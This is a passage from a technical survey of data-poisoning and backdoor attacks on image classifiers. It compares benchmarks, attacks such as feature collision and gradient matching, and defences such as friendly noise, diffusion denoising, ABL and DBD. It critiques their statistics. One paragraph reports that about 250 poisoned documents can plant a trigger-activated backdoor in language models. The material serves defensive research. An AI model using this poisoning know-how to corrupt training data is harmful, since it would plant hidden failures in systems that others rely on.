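Even 5,000 clean images can raise accuracy substantially. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on images that had passed through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. Accuracy ranged from 10.1% to 54.2% when every image was poisoned, and from 77.8% to 85.8% when 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, were left clean. Training on those 5,000 images alone gave 75.5%.

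This last figure is the right baseline for partial poisoning. If training on the mixture gives no higher accuracy than training on the clean images alone, the attacker has made the perturbed images worthless for training, even if overall accuracy is high. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) finds that perturbed images usually raise accuracy a little above what the clean ones give alone. In the filtered test, they added about 2 points with the new attack, FUSE, and 8 to 10 with the five older ones. The clean images also have to cover every class. When Cai and colleagues perturbed only the bird class, as Huang and colleagues had done, accuracy on birds again fell almost to zero.

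Yu and Sakuma designed an attack specifically for partial poisoning. They argue that the usual objective conflicts with itself, because the attacker wants a high loss on clean images while the victim is minimising the loss on clean images of the same kind. Their Parameter Matching Attack avoids the conflict by aiming for a particular bad network. The attacker trains this network on clean images plus the attacker's own images with random wrong labels, and then chooses perturbations that make normal training follow the same path. At each step t, the attacker minimises

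‖θ*_(t+1) − θ_(t+1)‖² / ‖θ*_(t+1) − θ*_t‖²,

where θ* are the weights of the bad network and θ those of a network trained on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The denominator keeps the objective useful late in training, when the weights change very little. In effect, the attack tries to reproduce the damage of label noise by altering only the images.

With a perturbation budget of 25/255, the attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 60.2% at 80% poisoning and 72.0% at 40%. With the standard 8/255, accuracy was 90.9% and 92.3%, so the attack depends on perturbations three times the usual size. Adversarial training hardly helped, reaching 63.4% at 80% poisoning. A simpler defence trains a separate model on each source and discards the sources whose models do badly on clean images. It identified the poisoned sources every time, but it requires knowing where each image came from and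 having some trustworthy images to test on.

### Newer attacks and defences

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) divides current defences into preprocessing, changes to training, and purification with generative models. According to the paper, preprocessing often fails against more complex perturbations, and purification needs elaborate models and extra data. Results from Cai and colleagues show that purification can also fail against a newer attack, FUSE. D-VAE, which purifies images with an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it), reached 88.95% to 91.77% against EM, LSP, AR and OPS, but only 12.23% against FUSE.

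FUSE trains a generator to make perturbations that still work after a random band of coarse or fine detail is removed, which makes them hard to filter out. JPEG compression at quality 10, combined with a low-pass filter, reached 54.56% accuracy against FUSE, compared with 81.93% against EM and 82.24% on clean images. Cai and colleagues did not include UEraser, AVATAR or greyscale conversion in these comparisons, so APBench's strongest defence remains untested against FUSE.

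Adversarial training reached only 10.80% accuracy against FUSE, which is surprising for an attack whose perturbations are limited to 8/255. Given the guarantee for adversarial training, either the defence budget was too small or the training loss stayed high. If the loss stayed high, a different training schedule might help.

Starting from a pretrained model may be a more practical defence. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, on poisoned CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 90.52% with clean data, 90.19% with EM and 86.24% with FUSE. CLIP reached 79.21% without fine-tuning, so the shortcut was unlikely to displace what the model had already learned. APBench trains its CIFAR-10 classifiers from scratch, so its results may overstate the threat to someone who starts from a pretrained model.

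### Checking the combined test against APBench

ERAT's sweeps over the noise rate end close to APBench's setting, where images are perturbed and few labels are wrong. The sweep results appear only as curves, but Zhang and colleagues give exact results for adversarial training without label noise. For image compression, the closest results given as numbers are for 40% asymmetric noise, which mislabels about 20% of the images. The first two rows below compare the same attack methods, and the last two compare closely related methods that use different norms.

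| Attack in combined test / APBench | Adversarial training, combined test | Adversarial training, APBench | Compression, combined test, with label noise | JPEG, APBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2C / DC | 78.6% | 76.9% | 10.2% | 83.6% |
| UP / EM | 75.3% | 82.5% | 10.1% | 80.7% |
| AP / TAP | 77.2% | 79.9% | 34.0% | 84.1% |
| UHP / HYPO | 81.1% | 81.5% | 10.2% | 85.2% |

For adversarial training, three of the four pairs agree to within three points. The gap is larger for EM, perhaps because the combined test uses one perturbation per class. The agreement in the other three pairs suggests that Zhang and colleagues ran adversarial training properly, and therefore that its collapse under their instance-dependent noise comes from the labels.

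The compression results conflict. Wrong labels cannot explain a fall in accuracy from over 80% to 10%, because adversarial training reached 70% to 82% on the same mislabelled data. Class-wise perturbations don't explain it either, because L2C gives each image its own perturbation, and the EM attack that Cai and colleagues defeated with JPEG compression was class-wise.

The settings are a more likely cause. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, raising the JPEG quality from 10 to 90 reduced accuracy against EM from 81.93% to 25.48%. Or Zhang and colleagues may have used a different form of compression. Reducing each colour to four levels, for example, gives only 37.94% accuracy against EM in APBench. Until someone repeats the experiment with strong JPEG compression, the combined test is poor evidence that compression fails when some labels are wrong.

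FUSE also casts doubt on the low end of ERAT's other sweep, where Zhang and colleagues treat a perturbation budget of 2/255 as leaving almost only label noise. At that budget, FUSE reduced the accuracy of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 to 11.00%, so a small budget approximates unperturbed images only if the attack is weak at that budget.

APBench also limits the claim that ERAT is best when there is almost no label noise. ERAT's competitors at that end of the sweep were adversarial training and compression. Zhang and colleagues cite UEraser but did not test it. In APBench, UEraser reaches 92.17% against DC and 93.61% against EM. ERAT reaches 93.78% on clean data, so it has little room to improve on those results.

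## The Maryland benchmark of 2021: how the set-up changes an attack's strength

An attacker who wants a network to misclassify one particular photograph can leave 99% of the training images alone. Clean accuracy, which APBench relies on, barely reflects the damage, since misclassifying one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points. Researchers therefore measure the attack's success rate over many training runs with different targets. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues at the University of Maryland showed that this rate depends heavily on how the victim trains the network, and proposed a standard test. Their benchmark measures attacks, but later papers have used it, usually with changes, to test defences.

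### Four attacks

Feature collision alters training photographs of dogs so that a network represents them much as it represents the target, such as a photograph of a bird. Each altered image, or poison, is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²,

where x_t is the target, x_b is the base image (the original dog photograph) and f(x) is the list of features that a trained network computes just before its final layer. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the bird, and the second keeps the picture close to the original dog. If β is small, the picture can change a great deal. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that this attack has made unrecognisable, although its inventors called it a clean-label attack. To enforce a perturbation budget, they drop the second term and clip the image back into the budget after every step.

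The convex polytope attack chooses several poisons together so that a weighted average of their features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, matches the target's features. If the match is exact, any final layer that classifies all the poisons as dogs must also classify the target as a dog.

The other two attacks are backdoors. The clean-label backdoor distorts its base images with adversarial perturbations and uses a small patch as the trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor is a version of feature collision. Its poisons show no patch, but their features resemble those of patched images. The attacker adds the patch only at test time.

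### Changing one component at a time

The original tests of these attacks had little in common. The feature collision test used 50 poisons and a variant of AlexNet, an old and fairly simple network. The convex polytope test used five poisons among 500 training images, with a perturbation budget of 25.5/255. The two backdoor tests used 500 and 800 poisons, both with a budget of 16/255. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated each setting, then changed one component at a time, running 100 trials per result. Each trial used a random target, base class and set of base images.

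| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| SGD and augmentation | 51% | 19% or 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (as original) | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation budget of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Features learned from CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (as original) | 2% |

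SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual way to train image classifiers, and augmentation here means random crops and mirror images. The tests in this row also normalise the colour values. For the convex polytope attack, the paper gives 19% in the text and 12% in the appendix.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with the Adam optimiser. Their results support this only for convex polytope. With normalisation, augmentation and Adam, feature collision succeeded in 42% of trials and convex polytope in 37%. Switching to SGD therefore weakened convex polytope further but did not weaken feature collision. Feature collision's fall from 92% must come from the changes to the images. This makes sense because the attacker matches the features of one exact arrangement of pixels, which a crop or a flip changes. Even flipping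 only the target image at test time reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7% and that of convex polytope to 40%.

The row for features learned from CIFAR-100 comes from a test that avoids a flaw in earlier experiments. Three of the attacks came from papers that described their tests as transfer learning (adapting a network trained on one dataset to another), although the victim network had already trained on clean versions of the same images. With separate datasets, feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor became much weaker, while convex polytope succeeded every time.

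### The sampling error of 100 trials

If an attack succeeds in a share p of N independent trials, the standard error of the success rate is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

At a success rate of 50%, 100 trials give a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 10 points either way. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so they must differ by about 14 points to be two standard errors apart. The original papers often used fewer trials: 30 for feature collision, 50 for convex polytope and only ten for the hidden-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 with random class pairs. With ten trials, a success rate of 69% has a standard error of almost 15 points.

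Most of the changes in the table are far too large to be chance. The smaller budget is a partial exception. All four attacks did worse at 8/255, but the falls from 88% to 80% and from 69% to 59% are each only about 1.5 standard errors. (The appendix even says that the hidden-trigger test already used 8/255 in its original setting, which contradicts the 16/255 given elsewhere in the paper.)

These results also show how a defence can look strong against an attack that was already weak. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeds in only 18% of trials on an undefended ResNet-18, and augmentation might reduce that further. If a researcher trained a ResNet-18 with a new defence and the attack succeeded in 10% of trials, comparing that with the original 69% would greatly exaggerate the defence's effect. The right comparison is an undefended network with the same architecture, optimiser, augmentation and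 poisons.

Even with this comparison, it is hard to measure a defence's effect on a weak attack. Showing that a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 10% to 5%, with a difference of two standard errors, would take about 220 trials with the defence and 220 without it. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time can't provide useful evidence for a defence at any practical number of trials.

### The standard tests

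In the Maryland benchmark, all attacks use the same randomly assigned targets and base images, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Backdoor attacks may use any 5 × 5 patch. There are two kinds of training:

- In transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the victim freezes a network that has learned its features from CIFAR-100, and trains only a new final layer. The training set has 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, including 25 poisons.
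- In training from scratch, the victim trains a new network on all 50,000 images, including 500 poisons.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker has a trained ResNet-18. In the white-box transfer test, the victim uses the same network. In the black-box test, the victim uses a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2, and the score is the average of the results for these two architectures. The from-scratch score averages the results for all three.

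The TinyImageNet tests allow 250 poisons and give the attacker a trained VGG16 instead. For transfer learning, the network learns its features from the first 100 classes and its final layer from the other 100. Each test has 100 trials, except training from scratch on TinyImageNet, which has 25 to save computation.

Schwarzschild and colleagues added two newer attacks. Bullseye Polytope refines convex polytope by placing the target's features near the centre of the poisons' features, instead of anywhere among them. Witches' Brew, also known as gradient matching, is meant for networks trained from scratch. It chooses the perturbations δ_i so that

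average over the poisons of ∇loss( f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i ) ≈ ∇loss( f_θ(x_t), y_adv ),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights θ, f_θ is now the whole network, and y_adv is the class the attacker wants. A training step that improves the network's answers on the poisons then also pushes it towards the wrong answer on the target.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
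|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Convex polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100.0% | 10.5% | 44.0% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26.0% | – | – | 32.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

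Bullseye Polytope is highly effective if the attacker knows the frozen network, but otherwise it rarely works on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 average for Witches' Brew combines very different success rates of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. On TinyImageNet, Witches' Brew succeeds 32% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 44%, but that difference is too small to rank them with 25 trials. Neither backdoor attack has a success rate above 10% in any column, so the benchmark in its original form is of little use for testing defences against them.

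A few entries are uncertain. The appendix gives 16% and 24% for feature collision and convex polytope in the white-box CIFAR-10 test, instead of 22% and 33%. On their public leaderboard, Schwarzschild and colleagues list feature collision at 32.0% in the black-box TinyImageNet test, where the paper has 2.0%. Anyone who submits an attack to the leaderboard must publish the poisoned datasets, which helps settle such questions because others can check the score without making new poisons.

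### Poisoned share against poison count

Papers usually state the attacker's budget as the poisoning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that using the same rate doesn't make tests comparable when the datasets differ in size. They kept the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, using each attack's original setting.

| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
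|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex polytope is the strongest attack on the smallest dataset and the weakest on the largest, while the clean-label backdoor goes from almost useless on the smallest to the strongest on the largest. Two papers that both report "1% poisoning" could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which attack is more dangerous if their datasets differ in size.

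The number of poisons isn't a sufficient measure either. In the benchmark's white-box transfer test, 100 feature-collision poisons succeeded in 59% of trials with 2,500 training images, but in only 23% with 10,000. The rates for convex polytope were 38% and 19%. The additional clean images evidently made the attacks harder.

For clean-label attacks, the poisoned share of the affected class may be more informative than the poisoned share of the dataset, because all the poisons come from one class. In CIFAR-10, 500 poisons are 1% of the dataset but 10% of the class. In TinyImageNet, 250 poisons are 0.25% of the dataset but half of a class, which may help explain why Bullseye Polytope does so much better there when the victim trains from scratch. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) defines the poisoning rate for clean-label backdoors as a share of the target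 class. At a rate of 10%, one such attack succeeded only 1.78% of the time without a defence, so the paper tests its defence at 50%.

A real attacker may struggle to poison even 10% of a class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog").

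In one attack on language models, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They inserted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although the poison made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, it failed. The result probably differs from feature collision because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison, whereas more clean photographs of birds help a network to classify the target bird correctly. *SilentCall* (2026)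 also finds that the count decides whether a backdoor takes hold, but this isn't true of every attack on language models. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studies a different attack, success depends on the share, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisons can even strengthen their effect.

### Friendly noise

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) loosely follows the benchmark to test a training-time defence. After five passes through the data, the defence finds the largest perturbation of each image, up to 16/255, that leaves the network's prediction nearly unchanged. It adds this "friendly" noise to the image for the rest of training, along with fresh random noise at every step. The idea is that a poison must closely match the target's features or gradient, so noise that is harmless to an ordinary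 image can still disrupt the match.

With 1% poisons and an attack budget of 16/255, Witches' Brew succeeded in 75% of undefended runs and in none of the defended ones. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 91.52%. The undefended attack was strong enough for a meaningful test, but the test used only 20 poisoned datasets. With no successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With none in 100, the limit would be 3%. The published error estimates for the defences in this test are also too small. They match p(1 − p)/√N, but the correct formula is √(p(1 − p)/N). The attack succeeded in 75% of runs against a rival defence called DeepKNN, and the paper gives an error of 4.2 points for that result when it should be 9.7.

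Another comparison in the paper changes both the defence and the set-up. The success rate of an attack called MetaPoison fell from 45% to 20%, and clean accuracy rose from 87.61% to 90.82%. Liu and colleagues explain that accuracy rose because the undefended network had trained without augmentation. Augmentation may also explain some of the fall in the attack's success rate.

In Liu and colleagues' transfer-learning test, the defence reduced the success rate of feature collision from 100% to 30% and that of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 35%, while clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 79%. The victim's network had learned its features from the same dataset, which they acknowledge favours the attacker. Feature collision therefore succeeded more often against a defended network in this test (30%) than against an undefended one in the Maryland benchmark (22%).

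Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor that works on networks trained from scratch, by including the random noise when generating the poisons. Its success rate against the defence rose from 21.5% to 31.1% over 24 datasets. Because this change is within the error, they conclude that the adaptation failed. But their error estimates imply a standard error of about 13 points for the difference, so the data are also compatible with a gain of 30 points.

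### Diffusion denoising

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add random noise to every training image and remove it with a pre-trained diffusion model, much as AVATAR does against availability poisoning. The denoising happens before training, but they compare it with several training-time defences. They use the benchmark's 100 trials with two changes. They raise the attack budget to 16/255, because in their view any defence can defeat attacks limited to 8/255. They also replace the 2,500-image training set, because it gave a clean accuracy of only about 70%, so a misclassified target could be an ordinary mistake rather than the result of poisoning.

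The second problem is easy to quantify. If a ten-class network has accuracy a and spreads its mistakes evenly, it assigns a target to the attacker's chosen class by accident with probability

(1 − a)/9.

At an accuracy of 70%, accidents alone would produce a success rate of about 3.3%. When Hong and colleagues ran the original 2,500-image test, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 2% of white-box trials and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 5%, so neither was clearly better than accident. With very strong denoising, accuracy fell to about 27% and the two rates rose to 12% and 9%. The defence had not helped the attacker, since accidents alone would produce a rate of about 8% at that accuracy. The backdoors remained weak in the revised test, at 1% and 7%, and Hong and colleagues excluded them from later comparisons.

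The table compares defences against the two strongest targeted attacks in the revised CIFAR-10 test. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | Witches' Brew, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (93.5%) | 65% (92.3%) |
| Adversarial training | 96% (90.3%) | 2% (66.5%) |
| Training with noisy gradients (DP-SGD) | 7% (93.9%) | 4% (76.0%) |
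| Friendly noise | 10% (90.2%) | 8% (87.6%) |
| Diffusion denoising | 0% (93.5%) | 9% (86.5%) |

Friendly noise and diffusion denoising are effectively tied against Witches' Brew, since a one-point difference in attack success rate is too small to be meaningful with 100 trials. Adversarial training stops Witches' Brew but hardly affects Bullseye Polytope. Hong and colleagues suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so adversarial training may add little. Tao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule out such a failure, because it limits the average loss on clean images, not the loss on one chosen target.

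The results for adversarial training also show how much a rival defence's settings matter. Liu and colleagues found that Witches' Brew succeeded in 60% of runs against adversarial training, compared with 2% here. Their adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 92.0%, compared with 66.5% here, which suggests they used a much milder version. Either study's result alone would give a misleading impression of the defence.

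Mild diffusion denoising reduced the success of Witches' Brew only from 71% to 54% when the attack used an ℓ2 budget of 3.48, the largest ℓ2 norm that a 16/255 perturbation can have on CIFAR-10. Stronger denoising reduced the attack's success to 10%, but clean accuracy fell to 72.3%.

Hong and colleagues also prove that predictions are safe against sufficiently small changes to the training data. In practice, the defence stops attacks far larger than those the proof covers. They conclude that either the proof understates the defence's protection or current attacks make poor use of the changes they are allowed. If the second explanation is right, low success rates in all these tests are partly due to the attackers' methods, and a better attack could change the ranking of the defences.

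### A newer defence that cleans the data

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, test a method that removes poisons before training against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The defender needs a small set of training images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. SAGE compares every other image with this set, using features learned from CIFAR-100, and removes those that most resemble the known poisons. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons from each attack and limited each attack's success to 5% or less, while discarding under 2% of the training data.

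Han and colleagues report how much data each defence discards alongside the attack's success rate, because a filter can defeat almost any attack by removing enough images. In their backdoor tests, the only other defence with a significantly lower attack success rate than SAGE discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50%. SAGE's results are not directly comparable with those of friendly noise or denoising, because SAGE needs verified poisons and those methods do not.

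### Easy and hard targets

Choosing targets at random makes a comparison fair, but the average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the benchmark's version of gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for 58.67% of the 900 image-class combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

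Much of this difference can be predicted without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and scored each test image by how often the networks classified it correctly across all passes. Attacks on images with low scores succeeded 93.83% of the time on average. For images with high scores, the success rate was as low as 47.28%, depending on which class the attacker chose.

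A defence can therefore lower the average attack success rate without protecting the most vulnerable images. If it stopped every attack except those that always succeed, the average in this experiment would fall from about 79% to 59%, but the attacker would still succeed every time against more than half of the combinations. Reporting success separately for easy and hard targets would show this.

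## BackdoorBench: every attack against every defence at five poisoning rates

*BackdoorBench* tests defences against much stronger backdoors than those in the Maryland benchmark. Most of its attacks succeed over 90% of the time on an undefended network. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) created it because researchers had been testing new methods against only a few earlier ones, on few datasets and networks.

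### The grid

The 2022 version tests each of eight attacks against each of nine defences at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses five networks and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German road signs in 43 classes. Counting the undefended runs, this gives 8 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 8,000 results. On CIFAR-10, the attacker alters between 50 and 5,000 images, depending on the rate.

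Every attack has one target class, "airplane" on CIFAR-10. BadNets adds a 3 × 3-pixel white patch, and Blended mixes in a faint Hello Kitty picture. LF adds a smooth pattern, WaNet warps the image slightly, and SSBA and Input-aware give each image its own trigger. LC and SIG are clean-label attacks, so they add the trigger only to aeroplane images.

The enlarged version (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests 12 attacks against 16 defences on four networks, with the same rates and datasets, and reports 11,492 pairs. A complete grid would have 15,360, but some combinations are impossible. Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, so a clean-label attack with a single target class can't reach a rate of 5% on either. Some defences also need batch normalisation, a type of layer that two of the four networks lack.

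Wu and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed across tests. According to the supplementary material, they took these settings from the original papers where they could, and otherwise searched for values that reproduced the published results. This is reasonable, because a real defender would not know the best settings for an unknown attack, but it can penalise a method whose settings suit only one dataset.

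### Robust accuracy

Besides clean accuracy and attack success rate, BackdoorBench measures robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to their true class, excluding images whose true class is the target class. Robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to a wrong class other than the target.

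On BackdoorBench's project page, some ruined models have a perfect attack success rate of 0%. One is a VGG-19 network that a defence called DBD trained on CIFAR-10 data poisoned by LC. Its clean accuracy was 10% and its robust accuracy 11.1%, so it was evidently giving every image the same label. For five other attacks, clean accuracy was also 10% but the attack success rate was 100%, presumably because the constant label was "airplane", the target class. Wu and colleagues found DBD unstable on VGG-19 without batch normalisation and left those results out of their paper.

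A defence can keep clean accuracy high and attack success low without removing the trigger's effect. Fine-pruning, a repair method that removes inactive neurons and then trains the network a little further, reduced the success rate of LC on an 18-layer ResNet to 0.5% and kept clean accuracy at 89.5%. Robust accuracy was 13.3%, so the trigger still made the model misclassify most images, though almost always as something other than an aeroplane.

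The enlarged benchmark also combines two of the measures in a defence effectiveness rate:

DER = ( max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1 ) / 2.

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The ruined VGG-19 scores 0.63, because the fall in attack success from 97.5% to 0% outweighs the fall in clean accuracy from 82.2% to 10%. A related measure replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in robust accuracy, and gives the same model 0.19. This second measure better indicates whether the defended model is usable.

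### Anti-backdoor learning

Most defences in BackdoorBench repair a model that has already been trained. Two of the original nine act during training, and they rely on opposite assumptions about which examples are suspicious.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), or ABL, assumes that a network fits poisoned examples faster than clean ones, because the trigger is an easy pattern to learn. In BackdoorBench, ABL has four steps:

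1. Train on the whole dataset for 20 epochs, with a rule that pushes the loss back up if it falls below 0.5.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.
3. Train on the remaining 99% for 60 epochs.
4. Train on the isolated examples for 20 epochs in reverse, raising their loss instead of lowering it.

ABL's last step is called unlearning. It does not require finding every poisoned image, because they share a trigger or a type of trigger, and unlearning the link between trigger and target class on some of them can break it for all. At a poisoning rate of 10%, at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images stay in the training set. But the isolated images must be mostly poisoned, because if they are clean, ABL unlearns useful examples and leaves the backdoor in place.

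### Decoupling-based training

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) introduces DBD, which prevents the network from seeing the attacker's labels while it learns its features:

1. Remove all the labels and train the feature layers by self-supervised learning, so that strongly altered copies of the same image get similar features. The alterations also damage many triggers.
2. Fix those layers and train a simple classifier on top, using all the recorded labels.
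3. Keep the labels of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, and remove the rest.
4. Train the whole network further by semi-supervised learning.

After DBD's first step, a dog image with a white corner and the label "airplane" should have features like those of other dog images. The classifier then fits the "airplane" label poorly, so the loss is high and DBD removes the label. ABL's rule of flagging low losses and DBD's rule of flagging high ones can both be right, because DBD changes how the network learns the features.

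Clean-label attacks undermine this reasoning. An aeroplane image with a trigger belongs with other aeroplane images and is correctly labelled, so there is no reason to expect a high loss. A self-supervised model may even learn the trigger as a feature of aeroplanes.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows BackdoorBench's results for an 18-layer ResNet. Each defended cell gives clean accuracy, attack success rate and robust accuracy, in that order.

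| Attack | Undefended: clean / attack | ABL: clean / attack / robust | DBD: clean / attack / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3% / 95.0% | 83.3% / 0.0% / 89.0% | 89.7% / 1.3% / 89.2% |
| Blended | 93.5% / 99.9% | 77.3% / 0.7% / 64.5% | 69.9% / 100.0% / 0.0% |
| LC | 84.6% / 99.9% | 65.3% / 0.0% / 52.7% | 61.7% / 0.0% / 54.0% |
| SIG | 84.5% / 98.3% | 57.8% / 0.0% / 60.0% | 60.7% / 100.0% / 0.0% |
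| LF | 93.2% / 99.3% | 81.7% / 0.2% / 84.8% | 51.0% / 99.7% / 0.1% |
| SSBA | 92.9% / 97.9% | 80.8% / 0.0% / 84.7% | 63.5% / 99.5% / 0.4% |
| Input-aware | 90.7% / 98.3% | 63.2% / 90.2% / 5.8% | 78.6% / 8.5% / 75.3% |
| WaNet | 91.3% / 89.7% | 83.2% / 0.0% / 85.9% | 80.9% / 6.6% / 77.6% |

The poisoning rate is almost certainly 10%, not the 1% given on the project page. With LC and SIG, the undefended network's clean accuracy is about 84.5%, nine tenths of its normal 93.9%. It apparently misclassifies all clean aeroplanes, as one would expect if every aeroplane in the training set carried the trigger. That requires 5,000 poisoned images, or 10% of the dataset. At 1%, 4,500 aeroplanes would have no trigger. VGG-19's clean accuracy falls similarly, from 91.4% to about 82%.

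ABL stops seven of the eight attacks, but its average clean accuracy is only 74.1%, compared with 90.2% for the undefended networks. Much of the loss seems to be in the target class, aeroplanes. With BadNets, robust accuracy on the other nine classes is 89.0%. If the trigger no longer has any effect, clean accuracy on those classes should be about the same. Overall clean accuracy is 83.3%, so the network would then recognise only about 32% of aeroplanes. Unlearning has probably weakened the network's ability to recognise aeroplanes as well as its response to the trigger.

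DBD stops four attacks and fails completely against the other four, although three of those change the labels and DBD should work well against such attacks. It may fail because BackdoorBench runs its self-supervised step for only 100 epochs. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) later ran that step for 1,000 epochs and found that DBD worked against both label-changing attacks they tested.

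DBD can also create a backdoor where ordinary training does not. On EfficientNet-B3, BadNets succeeded 9.5% of the time without a defence and 94.3% with DBD. Learning good features is evidently not enough if later training can still connect the trigger to the target class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* supports this with a defence that trains an extra branch of the network to absorb the backdoor. Separating only the features of the two branches failed in every case because the classifier adapted. When both features and predictions were separated, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% in the main branch and stayed at 100% in the extra one.

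### Why more poison can make a defence work better

A higher poisoning rate usually makes an attack more successful when there is no defence, but it can make an attack less successful against ABL. When Wu and colleagues ran the LC attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images that ABL isolated was poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, whereas all 500 were poisoned at 10%.

The rate affects how quickly the network learns the trigger. If g_c and g_p are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples, each training step follows on average

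(1 − ρ) · g_c + ρ · g_p.

Poisoned examples all push the network towards one class, so their gradients are more alike than those of clean examples. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch of 128 images contains about 13 poisoned ones. At 0.1%, only about one batch in eight contains any. The network can then learn the ordinary classes first, and the poisoned images no longer stand out by their low loss.

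Wu and colleagues confirmed much of this by recording the losses during training. The loss on poisoned images usually fell faster than the loss on clean ones, especially with a higher poisoning rate or a stronger trigger. With BadNets, the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, even though the backdoor eventually worked. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because random changes to the training images disrupt its small trigger patch.

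The jump from 0 to 500 with LC may exaggerate the effect of the rate. At 5%, half the aeroplanes are clean, so the network has to learn what aeroplanes look like. At 10%, all of them carry the trigger, so the network can recognise the class from the trigger alone, as in class-wise availability poisoning. Comparing 1% with 5% would avoid this special case.

At low poisoning rates, ABL also isolates more images than were poisoned. At 0.1%, CIFAR-10 contains only 50 poisoned images, so at least 450 of the 500 that ABL isolates must be clean. Its success at finding poisoned images at low rates was very unstable across reruns with five random seeds, so a single run is weak evidence of how well the method works there.

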